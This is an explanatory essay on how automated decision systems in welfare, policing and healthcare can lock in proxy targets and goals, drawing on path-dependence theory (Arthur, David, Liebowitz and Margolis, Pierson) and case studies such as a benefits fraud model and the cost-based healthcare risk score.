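# Path dependence and lock-in from deployed automated decision systems

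## How an institution's goal becomes a computer's target

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes an institution's decisions about people. Welfare agencies use such systems to assess claims and look for fraud, police forces to decide where to patrol, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60 per cent of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use a risk assessment tool for pretrial release decisions.

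An institution installs an automated decision system to pursue a goal that it states in words, such as relieving hardship, keeping the public safe or treating the sickest first. The computer has to be given a narrower target, a quantity that somebody can measure and store, such as the number of overpayments detected. If the institution later changes its goal, it has to change the target as well, and by then the target may be built into contracts, records and staff routines. This raises the worry of lock-in, a state in which an arrangement persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, even when a better alternative is available.

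### Written rules, learned rules and advice

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers translate existing rules into code, such as an agency's eligibility criteria. In the second, developers fit software to past human judgements so that it imitates them, as when an essay grader is fitted to teachers' old marks. In the third, the institution picks an outcome it cares about and uses a statistical method to find which facts about people predict it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call it "predictive optimization" when machine learning is used to forecast people's futures and make decisions about them based on those forecasts.

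Simple systems that follow written rules can still cause harm. EPIC's *What's in a Name*, a survey of legal definitions by a US privacy group, warns that a less complex system is not necessarily less harmful. The textbook chapter describes a form for assessing whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and one assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

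The most important difference here is where officials argue about values. When they write rules by hand, they argue over the criteria and how much each should count. With a predictive system, they argue over the target, if they argue at all, and the weights come from the data. This can be an improvement, because the purpose of hand-written rules is often hidden. The same chapter reports a study of US housing authorities, which ranked veterans above households with severe rent burdens and rarely made their reasons explicit. To build a predictive system, they would have had to name an outcome.

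Automation also comes in degrees. Canada's federal rules, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, cover any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines full automation as a system deciding about a client on its own. Partial automation includes giving an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The influence of such advice varies a good deal. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

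The Canadian guide leaves out software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That makes sense for a directive about judgement. The exclusion matters less for lock-in, because an age limit written into code implements someone's goal just as a score does.

### A benefits office automates its fraud checks

A hypothetical office pays a monthly housing supplement to 1,000 households. A law created the supplement to relieve hardship among tenants who cannot cover their rent. After a newspaper story about cheating, the director orders automated checks for overpayment. The director has already made a choice of values by targeting overpayment rather than the ways the office can fail its tenants, which include paying too little, paying late, and never reaching people who qualify.

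Proven fraud is rare and takes years to establish, so the analysts instead count cases where "an investigator recorded an overpayment of more than 200 euros". This target treats honest mistakes, including the office's own, the same as fraud, and it leaves out underpayments. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this step problem formulation and illustrates it with a bank that wants creditworthy borrowers and ends up predicting missed payments. Wang and colleagues list similar substitutions in deployed systems, where "child maltreatment" became placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years, and "medical risk" became healthcare costs.

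People can choose a computer's target without intending much by the choice. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that the team negotiated its problem definitions as it went along, rarely with explicit attention to values. The available data and the limits of the team's methods shaped the question as much as the client's objective did.

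The office next needs past records. It has files on claims that its investigators examined over five years, mostly after tip-offs or on a hunch. Somebody decides which years to use, which facts about a household to include, and how long an old mistake should count. The last decision is not a technical matter. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years because of a view about how others ought to judge a person.

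A statistical method uses these files to give each current claim a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated percentage chance that an investigation would find an overpayment. The analysts choose the type of model and its inputs. Mitchell and colleagues note that one person can score higher than another with one set of inputs and lower with a different set. A manager then sets the threshold, the score at which something happens to the claimant.

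How the office responds is a separate choice. Here it suspends the payment and opens an investigation, but it could have phoned the tenant, or asked for a payslip and kept paying in the meantime. Discussions of fairness tend to take the available actions as given. Mitchell and colleagues criticize this in the pretrial case, where the usual options are release, bail or detention but could also include text-message reminders or help with transport to court.

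The investigator's finding goes into the files as a new record, and once a year the analysts retrain the model on the enlarged files. Retraining changes the model's weights but not its target. The procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether overpayments are still the right thing to look for, though retraining is an obvious time to do so.

Retraining can also create a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions affect the data later used to train or judge it. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), this kind of loop exists only if the system's decisions affect which new records enter the files, however often analysts retrain it. The benefits office has such a loop because only claims above the threshold are investigated and therefore produce findings. A loop can also form when a decision changes a person's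 circumstances. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a bank charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

### Who pays for the errors

Suppose an all-seeing auditor checked all 1,000 claims and found 100 overpayments, spread over the scores like this:

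| Score | Claims | Overpaid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The scores are well calibrated, meaning that predicted chances match observed frequencies. Of the 50 claims with a score of 60, 30, or 60 per cent, contain an overpayment. Calibration is a property of the group, so the score does not establish whether any one tenant's claim contains an overpayment.

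Ranking accuracy, which statisticians call AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen overpaid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here it is about 0.81, slightly better than the 0.7 to 0.8 that *When is automated decision making legitimate?* reports as typical of models in use.

Now the manager moves the threshold. A false positive is a claim that the system flags although nothing is wrong with it.

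| Threshold | Claims suspended | Overpayments caught | False positives | Overpayments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 20 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| 10 | 500 | 90 | 410 | 10 |

Calibration and ranking accuracy are identical in all three rows because the scores have not changed, so the manager cannot use measures of the model's quality to choose a row. The choice depends on how bad each error is. The same textbook's chapter on *Classification* gives the general rule: the threshold for acting is a chance of one half if both errors are equally bad, and higher if false positives are worse.

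Suspending a claim is worthwhile when the chance of an overpayment multiplied by the harm of missing it exceeds the chance that the claim is correct multiplied by the harm of wrongly suspending it. At a score of 20, those chances are 0.2 and 0.8, so missing an overpayment has to be more than four times as bad as wrongly suspending a claim. At a score of 10, it has to be more than nine times as bad. A manager who sets the cutoff at 10 because the investigators have time for 500 cases has accepted that ratio without working it out.

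The two errors also affect different people. The office loses money when it misses an overpayment, while a tenant loses rent money because of a false positive. The sum also treats every wrongful suspension as equally harmful, even though a tenant with savings can wait out an investigation that would leave another tenant homeless. Mitchell and colleagues find this assumption of equal harm throughout the standard ways of evaluating predictions.

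### Three questions that get confused

A system works as specified if its code follows the written rule or its scores predict the target. Some systems fail to do this. The company Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, but Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study of the deployed tool found 0.63. Good results can also mislead, because analysts normally test a model on files they held back, and those files come from the same investigators as the training files. Passi and Barocas observe that if the investigators' labels are wrong in the same way throughout, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

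The same threshold can affect groups differently. Suppose 400 of the tenants have irregular earnings and 600 have steady ones, and that the scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. With the threshold at 20, the office could still suspend 104 of the 337 correct claims from irregular earners (31 per cent) and 36 of the 563 from steady earners (6 per cent). This can happen because overpayments are more common among people whose income varies. People disagree about whether this is acceptable. *Classification* explains that even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates when the underlying rates differ, so forcing the error rates to match makes predictions worse for somebody. Others reply that unequal error rates show who is harmed by mistakes.

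The goal itself may be wrong. The office could fix its labels and equalise its error rates, and it would still be looking for overpayments while eligible tenants went without. Mitchell and colleagues note that a model that successfully advances a goal remains unacceptable to anyone who rejects that goal. A bad target is also easy to confuse with a bad goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs and so understated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. The usual account is that its makers wanted to find the patients in greatest need and chose a poor measure of need. But the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs, in which case the measure was a good one and the objection is to the goal.

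Accuracy and group fairness can be measured, which may be why they crowd out the question about the goal. The same chapter notes that critics often attack a system's fairness between groups because that argument is easier to make, and that firms can then fix the disparity without answering the deeper complaint. Some researchers want the goal examined first. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a set of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may optimise a status quo policy, improving how scarce help is rationed when providing more help would better serve the stated goal.

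### The argument in four premises

The case that automation fixes a goal in place runs as follows.

1. A system encodes the goal in force when somebody builds it. In the benefits office, one director's worry about cheating became the definition of a successful check.
2. The system's results then seem to confirm that goal. Every overpayment found goes into the files as a success, and a tenant who gave up on claiming leaves no record at all.
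3. Leaving costs more than entering. Once staff, records and contracts have formed around the target, changing it means changing them too.
4. So the goal outlives the reasons for it. The newspaper story is long forgotten and the office is still looking for overpayments.

The last of these is a conclusion, and the other three are not enough to establish it. It also requires that the institution had good reason to change course and that nobody with the power to do so looked. Finally, it requires a comparison with offices that run on paper, which have also kept up pointless routines for decades. *Why AI is just automation*, a Brookings essay, treats bureaucracy as much the same kind of rule-following, carried out by people instead of machines. If a paper office would have kept the same goal for just as long, automation has not locked anything in.

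## Path dependence and lock-in: what the terms claim

Economists popularized the terms path dependence and lock-in in the 1980s to explain why a market might settle on one technology when another would have served as well or better. Path dependence is a claim about how an arrangement came about, and lock-in is a claim about how hard it is to leave. An office that has kept the same goal for decades may be locked in, or it may simply never have tried to change. Either path dependence or lock-in can occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

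The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path-dependent if long-past events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on how it ends. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described lock-in as a state in which a small tax or subsidy can't change what people choose. Arthur's example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and paying a few drivers to switch wouldn't change the outcome. The winning side need not be the better one, because a chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first morning, might have decided it.

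### Arthur's model with numbers

Arthur published the standard version of the model in 1989. To see how it works, suppose that welfare offices are giving up paper and that each has to pick one of two free formats, A or B, for its claim records. City offices naturally prefer A and rural offices prefer B. The offices choose one at a time and never switch, and either kind is equally likely to come next. Each earlier user makes a format more useful to the next office, for instance by finding faults in it and writing tools for it. In invented units, the payoffs are:

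| Office | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10 + 2 for each earlier user of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier user of B |
| Rural | 5 + 2 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier user of B |

The first office picks its favourite. Suppose A later has three more users than B. A rural office naturally prefers B by 5 units, but A's lead is worth 6 units to it, so it picks A. City offices prefer A anyway, so every office picks A from then on and the lead can only grow. A lead of two isn't enough, because it is worth only 4 units. The same happens in reverse if B gets three ahead.

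In general, everyone chooses A once its lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s, where bS and aS are the starting payoffs of B and A for the adopters who prefer B, and s is the value that each earlier user adds (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the 1989 version). With the numbers above, the threshold is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, so A needs a lead of three users.

Until one format is three ahead, each new office is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. This is a random walk, and the standard mathematics gives each format an even chance of winning at the start. If the first office is in a city, A's chance rises to two in three, and if the second is too, it rises to five in six, although nobody has learned anything about which format is better. One format is certain to win eventually, after nine offices on average.

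Early intervention requires a smaller bonus. A bonus of slightly more than 1 unit would bring the next rural office back to B when A leads by three users to none, but it would take more than 35 units when A leads by twenty to none.

All of this depends on payoffs that rise with use. If each new user made a format less attractive, perhaps because the offices had to queue for the same technicians, offices would drift towards the less popular format, and the two formats would end up with equal shares whatever order the offices came in. So someone claiming path dependence has to point to a process that magnifies early events, not just say that history matters.

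The two formats in this example are mirror images, so it makes little overall difference which one wins. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss another of Arthur's examples, in which the result can be bad. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster, and B becomes the better choice once there are more than thirty adopters. The adopters are all alike, so after the first picks A, everyone else does too, and no one adopts B. This is lock-in without path dependence, because the order in which the adopters arrive makes no difference.

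Arthur thought the most common real case fitted none of these models. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, users and equipment adapt to it, and then conditions change. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of Britain's railways. An office that automates its fraud checks after a scandal could likewise be left with a target that made some sense when it was chosen but no longer does.

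### Was the keyboard a mistake?

David's evidence was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873. It did badly at first, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs were already overcoming the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

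David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed around Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A touch typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the same layout. As employers bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and as more typists learned it, employers had more reason to buy the machines. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

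The claim that QWERTY is a bad keyboard needs separate evidence, and for this David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout patented by August Dvorak. According to David, the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If he is right, employers passed up large savings for decades. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout.

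Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that people run together three different claims, which they call degrees of path dependence. They illustrate them with VHS and Betamax, the rival videotape formats of the 1970s:

- **First degree.** The formats were equally good and an accident picked VHS. Nobody lost by it.
- **Second degree.** Betamax turned out to be better, but in ways that buyers couldn't have known about when they chose. They may regret the result, but they decided as well as they could.
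- **Third degree.** Somebody knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better. A feasible arrangement would have brought about the better result at a cost below the benefit, and it still didn't happen.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that somebody could have corrected. The standard is strict because Liebowitz and Margolis count every cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. If a better keyboard would save an employer 100 euros per typist but retraining costs 150, the employer is right to keep QWERTY. A high switching cost is a reason to stay, so critics who use the term "lock-in" can't show that staying is a mistake by pointing to that cost alone.

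They expect third-degree cases to be rare in markets, because whoever spots the better option can make money from it. In the example where A pays 10 and B pays 4, a company that owned B could subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. The history of video recorders supports their view. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling it within months of RCA launching VHS machines there in 1977. The two were technically very similar, but VHS tapes ran longer, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. The guide to Arthur's model still gives VHS as an example of an inferior technology that won.

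Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely participants in a market were to stay with an inferior product. They found no cases of it. This is a serious problem for the keyboard story as a general account of markets, but a housing office doesn't operate in a market.

### Why politics may be worse at correcting itself

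In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues that the forces that correct bad choices in markets are much weaker in politics. Public agencies seldom have rivals that could take over their clients. A tenant who gets poor service from the housing office, for example, can't take the claim to a competitor. Officials also have no equivalent of prices to judge how well they are doing, and when results are poor, it is hard to work out which part of a complicated policy is responsible.

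Timing also discourages politicians from changing course, because they face the drawbacks themselves and the benefits often arrive after they have left office. Pierson quotes a remark attributed to David Stockman, who as US budget director in 1981 declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a policy hard to repeal so that their opponents can't undo it after the next election.

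Pierson defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of the alternatives. Arthur had identified four conditions that produce this effect: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, gains from doing what others do, and the expectation that others will do the same. Pierson finds all four in public institutions and adds political power, since a group that wins office can rewrite the rules in its own favour.

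Pierson also disputes that only third-degree cases matter. Remediability is a reasonable standard for deciding what to do now, but a social scientist may want to know why a country ended up with a particular policy even if nobody could have foreseen the trouble. Both points seem right, but a critic who wants an agency to scrap a system has to meet the stricter standard of remediability.

The argument gives reasons to expect more lock-in in politics but does not measure it. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of 58 very large American voluntary associations going back to the 1830s, of which 26 were still very large. That is impressive persistence, but an association can also last because people still like it. Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at once, and Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric units. He thinks such jumps are much harder when switching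 costs are high than when the main difficulty is getting everyone to move together.

*On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) applies the idea to a single organisation and divides the process into three phases. At first managers have a fairly wide choice, though never a completely free one. Then one decision sets off a self-reinforcing process in which staff get good at a routine, other departments arrange their work around it, and dropping it becomes steadily harder. In the last phase the pattern is more or less fixed, and people can make only minor changes. In a benefits office, for example, staff might adjust the threshold every year but never change the target.

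A fixed pattern can still be beneficial. Sydow and colleagues use "rationality shift" for the point at which changed circumstances make such a pattern harmful. They mention Polaroid and Kodak, whose skills had served them well until photography went digital. An office could therefore be locked in for years without anyone noticing, because nobody has yet had a reason to change the pattern.

They also say that path dependence is the exception among organisational routines. Even a locked-in pattern lasts only as long as people keep repeating the actions that make it up, such as an investigator opening each file.

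### A test in four parts

These arguments can be combined into a test for harmful, path-dependent lock-in. A case has to meet all four conditions.

1. **Real alternatives existed at the start.** If the institution could only ever have chosen one system, early events didn't decide anything.
2. **Somebody can name a self-reinforcing mechanism.** "We have had it for twenty years" is not a mechanism. "The agency trains every caseworker on it, so each year more of them would need retraining" is one.
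3. **Leaving costs more than entering did.** The costs include money, staff time and political effort. In Arthur's model, this is the bonus that grows from 1 unit to 35.
4. **The result is worse by the goals the institution now holds.** Without this condition the test would condemn every durable arrangement, including the side of the road people drive on.

The first two conditions establish path dependence, the third establishes that the institution would have trouble abandoning the system, and the last establishes harm. None of them determines whether the institution should abandon it. Suppose removing a system would cost 3 million euros. If a replacement would bring benefits worth 5 million, keeping the old system is a third-degree mistake. If the benefits are worth 2 million, the institution should keep the old system, even though it would have been better off choosing differently at the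 start.

That calculation depends on whose costs and benefits it includes. An office that counts its own retraining bill but not the rent arrears of wrongly suspended tenants will underestimate the cost of keeping its software. Liebowitz and Margolis use total social benefit in their definition, so the tenants' losses count. But the tenants are poorly placed to make the office count them, because they can't pay it to change its software.

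The condition about goals has its own difficulty because an institution's goals can adapt to its system. After ten years of counting overpayments, the staff of the benefits office may believe that the office exists to find them, and by that standard nothing has gone wrong. The obvious check is the law that created the supplement, whose purpose is still to relieve hardship. If the legislature openly debated the matter and decided to give overpayments priority, people could object to the new goal, but they couldn't fairly describe the office as trapped in an old one.

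### Three hard cases

A pensions agency runs a payment program from the 1980s that costs 2 million euros a year and pays people the right amounts. A new program would cost 15 million to build and 1 million a year to run, and would last ten years. That comes to 2.5 million a year, so the agency is right to keep the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis state the general rule: a firm will keep an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running its replacement. The agency's case is at most first-degree path dependence and fails the condition about harm, though someone might call the agency locked in.

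The answer could change even if the program stays the same. Suppose parliament decides that pensions should take account of years spent caring for relatives, and the old program has no way to record them. The system would then serve the agency's goals less well, and the comparison would have to include the pensioners who would get too little. Arthur thought this kind of case was the most common.

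A bad system isn't path-dependent if only a law keeps it in place. Suppose a legislature orders courts to use a risk score. The judges dislike it, no other office relies on it, and it gets no more useful or popular with time. The courts would stop using it if the law were repealed. The score may do a great deal of harm, but no self-reinforcing mechanism keeps it going. The remedy is also different, because reformers need votes to repeal the law rather than a migration plan.

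The case gets harder if the legislature passed the law by a simple majority but required two thirds to repeal it. Repeal is then harder than passage was, and the courts are locked in. But lawmakers created that obstacle deliberately when they passed the law, and it hasn't grown since. Pierson's work suggests looking at the law's later effects. If a company sells the score and uses its profits to lobby against repeal, the law has started to generate support for keeping it, which is a self-reinforcing mechanism.

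**A contract that blocks new software but not a new policy.** The benefits office has signed a seven-year contract with a supplier and would have to pay a large penalty to leave. Under the same contract, the director may raise the threshold, stop suspending payments, or tell the analysts to predict underpayments instead. The office is therefore locked in to the software but can still change its goal. Anyone applying the test has to say first what is supposed to be locked in, because the answer can differ for the software, the target and the goal.

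A contract can make the policy harder to change if the supplier charges 200,000 euros for every change to the target, or owns the past records that the analysts would need. An office could also replace its supplier easily but keep the same policy, by asking the new supplier to build exactly the same overpayment model.

### Similar terms

Vendor lock-in is the usual name for the supplier's side of that last case, in which a customer can't easily switch to another supplier. It concerns who provides a product, so a public body can avoid it by writing its own software and still be unable to give up the goal that the software serves.

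Function creep happens when people start using a system for things beyond its original purpose. Suppose the tax department starts using the housing office's overpayment scores to choose people for audit. In one respect this is the reverse of lock-in, because the purpose has changed, but it can still lead to lock-in. Once several departments depend on the scores, the housing office can't switch them off without disrupting the others. Some writers compare welfare systems to a ratchet, which turns easily in only one direction.

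Value lock-in, a term found mostly in writing about the long-term future, means that a whole society's values become fixed for a very long time. A related worry is that chatbots could harden shared beliefs by repeating them back to people. A legislature that still has other values can change the goal of a benefits office, but under society-wide value lock-in there might be nobody left with both the wish and the power to make such a change. Evidence that one agency is stuck is therefore weak evidence that a civilisation could be.

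Lock-in is hardest to tell apart from plain inertia, the general tendency of organisations to carry on as before, because the two look the same from outside. Sydow and colleagues distinguish them by their history. In theories of inertia, rigidity is a lasting trait of organisations, while path dependence results from a process that began with open choices and narrowed them. An investigator can compare how hard the system would have been to change in its first year with how hard it would be to change now. If the difficulty has hardly risen, the office is probably not locked in. It may have kept looking for overpayments for ten years only because nobody proposed stopping, in which case it could decide to stop in a single meeting.

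## How automation can fix a goal that nobody reviewed

The worry that automation preserves old arrangements is nearly as old as office computing. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers had arrived in time to rescue American institutions that might otherwise have had to change. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes his conclusion that the computer "was used to conserve America's social and political institutions".

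Weizenbaum thought that change had been coming and that computers prevented it. His claim goes further than the first premise of the argument, which is only that a system encodes the goal in force when somebody builds it.

### Weizenbaum's banks

In one of the book's examples, the engineer J. W. Forrester told the US Navy in a memorandum that people in a large organisation couldn't pass information to one another fast enough for modern air warfare. Weizenbaum answered that the armed forces could also have stopped making decisions of that kind, or reorganised so that smaller units made them. Computers allowed commanders to keep planning centrally.

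Weizenbaum gave a second example in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper. In about 1960, American banks expected to handle far more cheques as the population grew. Without computers, Weizenbaum said, they might have had to decentralise or regionalise, which he called a "social invention". They bought machines instead and stayed much as they were. Weizenbaum had helped to design the Bank of America's system, but the social consequences never occurred to him at the time. He was enjoying himself and was busy with problems such as getting a machine to read cheques that customers had crumpled in their pockets.

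The designer's account is better evidence for the premise than the history is, because it shows how a large organisation can automate a central process while the people doing the work think only about how to make it run. We can't know what the banks would have done without computers in the 1960s. They might have hired more clerks or charged more for cheques. Weizenbaum's examples are also mostly about an institution's structure, which can change while its goal stays the same. A bank that split itself into regions would still have been trying to make money from its customers' deposits.

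The book also contains some evidence that deciding to buy a computer can prompt the kind of review that automation supposedly prevents. Weizenbaum wrote that during the first decade of business computing, managers who had decided to buy a computer on flimsy grounds often then studied their operations thoroughly to work out what the machine should do. Many of these studies found ways to improve the business, sometimes radically, that didn't need a computer. Many of the firms then installed the computer anyway, for reasons such as fashion or prestige.

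Those studies were about how the work should be done, and a firm can settle that question thoroughly without asking what the work is for. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that people were letting technology determine which questions they asked. Presented with a huge data bank, an ordinary person might ask "Do we need these things?", while a technically minded person asks how to make it safe.

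In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977), the computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz traced this habit to a popular theory of management. The economist Herbert Simon had divided decision-making into finding situations that call for a decision, working out possible responses, and choosing one. Managers could then think of themselves as something like scientists, testing hypotheses about what works. Mowshowitz objected that managers, unlike scientists, pursue the organisation's goals rather than knowledge, and that the theory takes those goals as given. Efficiency starts to look like a universal value, although the organisation has defined it by its own costs and benefits.

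Mowshowitz also thought the same technology could in principle support very different kinds of organisation, a concession that weakens the case against computers. He therefore looked for the explanation in the history of bureaucracy. On that view, an office running on paper would also take its goals as given, so anyone who blames automation has to identify an effect on goals that is stronger with software than with paper.

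### A health programme that predicted cost

One possible way automation locks in an unreviewed goal is by replacing the intended goal with a target that is easier to record. The best-documented case is a US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial score, which hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

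Researchers usually have to study such products from outside because the companies keep them secret, but this team had the inputs, the scores and what later happened to the patients. The sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

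Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to qualify automatically.

The score had this effect because it predicted spending. Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and cost 8,442 dollars a year, while White patients had 1.2 and cost 7,540. Dividing cost by number of illnesses is crude, but it gives about 4,400 dollars of care per illness for Black patients and 6,300 for White patients. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits with doctors and more emergency department visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in spending to unequal access to care. Patients who can't easily get treatment run up smaller bills, which the software scored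 as lower risk.

An ordinary quality check would have missed this. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for both groups. The software was doing what it was specified to do, so someone had to compare its scores with illness, which was not in the specification, to find the problem.

The goal had changed twice before it reached the software. The programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because analysts would have to work out how each patient would do with and without the programme, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then used future cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this second step. The first may also be wrong, since some very sick people have conditions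 that extra appointments can't do much about, and a system that predicted illness perfectly would still give them priority.

Newspapers widely reported that a corrected score would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, a figure that comes from a simulation. As NIHCM, a US healthcare research foundation, describes it, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result measures how far the score was from treating equally sick people equally, but it doesn't predict what a new model would achieve. When the researchers trained their own models, which differed only in their target, the Black share of the top-scoring group was 14.1 per cent with total cost as the target and 26.7 per cent with chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly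 doubled the share but left it well below 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then worked unpaid to improve the product. HealthExec, a trade news site, reports that retraining the model on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The measure of bias was the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original figure was nearly 50,000, so an 84 per cent cut leaves about 8,000. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York regulators told the vendor, Optum, to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. None of this establishes that hospitals replaced the score they were using with the improved prototype.

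The case has since become a standard test for methods of finding bad targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used it to test a technique for comparing possible targets. Using data on only 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, the technique identified which of three targets (chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) produced the least bias. A person had to supply those three options. A method like this can catch a poor measure of need, but it can't suggest that the programme should pursue a different goal.

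Automated systems often encode the closest available record of an organization's current goal rather than the goal itself. Insurance claims, for example, arrive in a standard form for every patient, while a measure of illness has to be pieced together from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Similarly, Passi and Barocas followed a corporate team that set out to improve the quality of sales leads for car dealers but moved towards predicting people's credit scores as one data source after another proved unusable.

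Offices that work on paper also replace their goals with measures that are easier to track. For example, a manager may judge caseworkers by the number of files they close. But a caseworker who knows that the count is a poor measure can still stop to help someone, whereas software that ranks patients by predicted cost can't take account of anything its designers left out.

### Settling what a law means before anyone applies it

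A substitution can happen even without prediction, when programmers are only trying to implement the law. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, thinks this is inherent in code. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) uses that term for legal norms or policies written as computer code, both in systems that act on their own and in systems that only advise. One of her examples is fraud detection software that stops a person's benefits when it flags them as a probable cheat.

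Her argument starts from how written law normally works. A legislature passes a text, officials interpret it and apply it to particular people, and a court can rule that the officials got it wrong. These steps happen at different times and involve different people, and they leave room for argument because laws use words such as "reasonable", whose meaning depends on circumstances. Lawyers call this open texture. Hildebrandt regards it as an advantage because it lets an old law cover situations its drafters never imagined.

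Programmers who turn a law into code must put each requirement in a form from which a computer can derive a result, so they must decide exactly which cases it covers. That decision is an interpretation of the law, and once the code is running, it also determines how the law is applied. Hildebrandt writes that code-driven law will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

The housing supplement law, for example, helps tenants who "cannot cover their rent". A programmer needs a number, so the team settles on rent above 40 per cent of last month's income. A tenant then loses her job on the third of the month. Her income last month was high enough that the program rejects her claim, although she plainly can't cover the rent. An officer working from the text could have seen that, and could also have asked whether paying her would serve the law's purpose. The program contains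 only the 40 per cent threshold, with no record of the hardship it was supposed to indicate.

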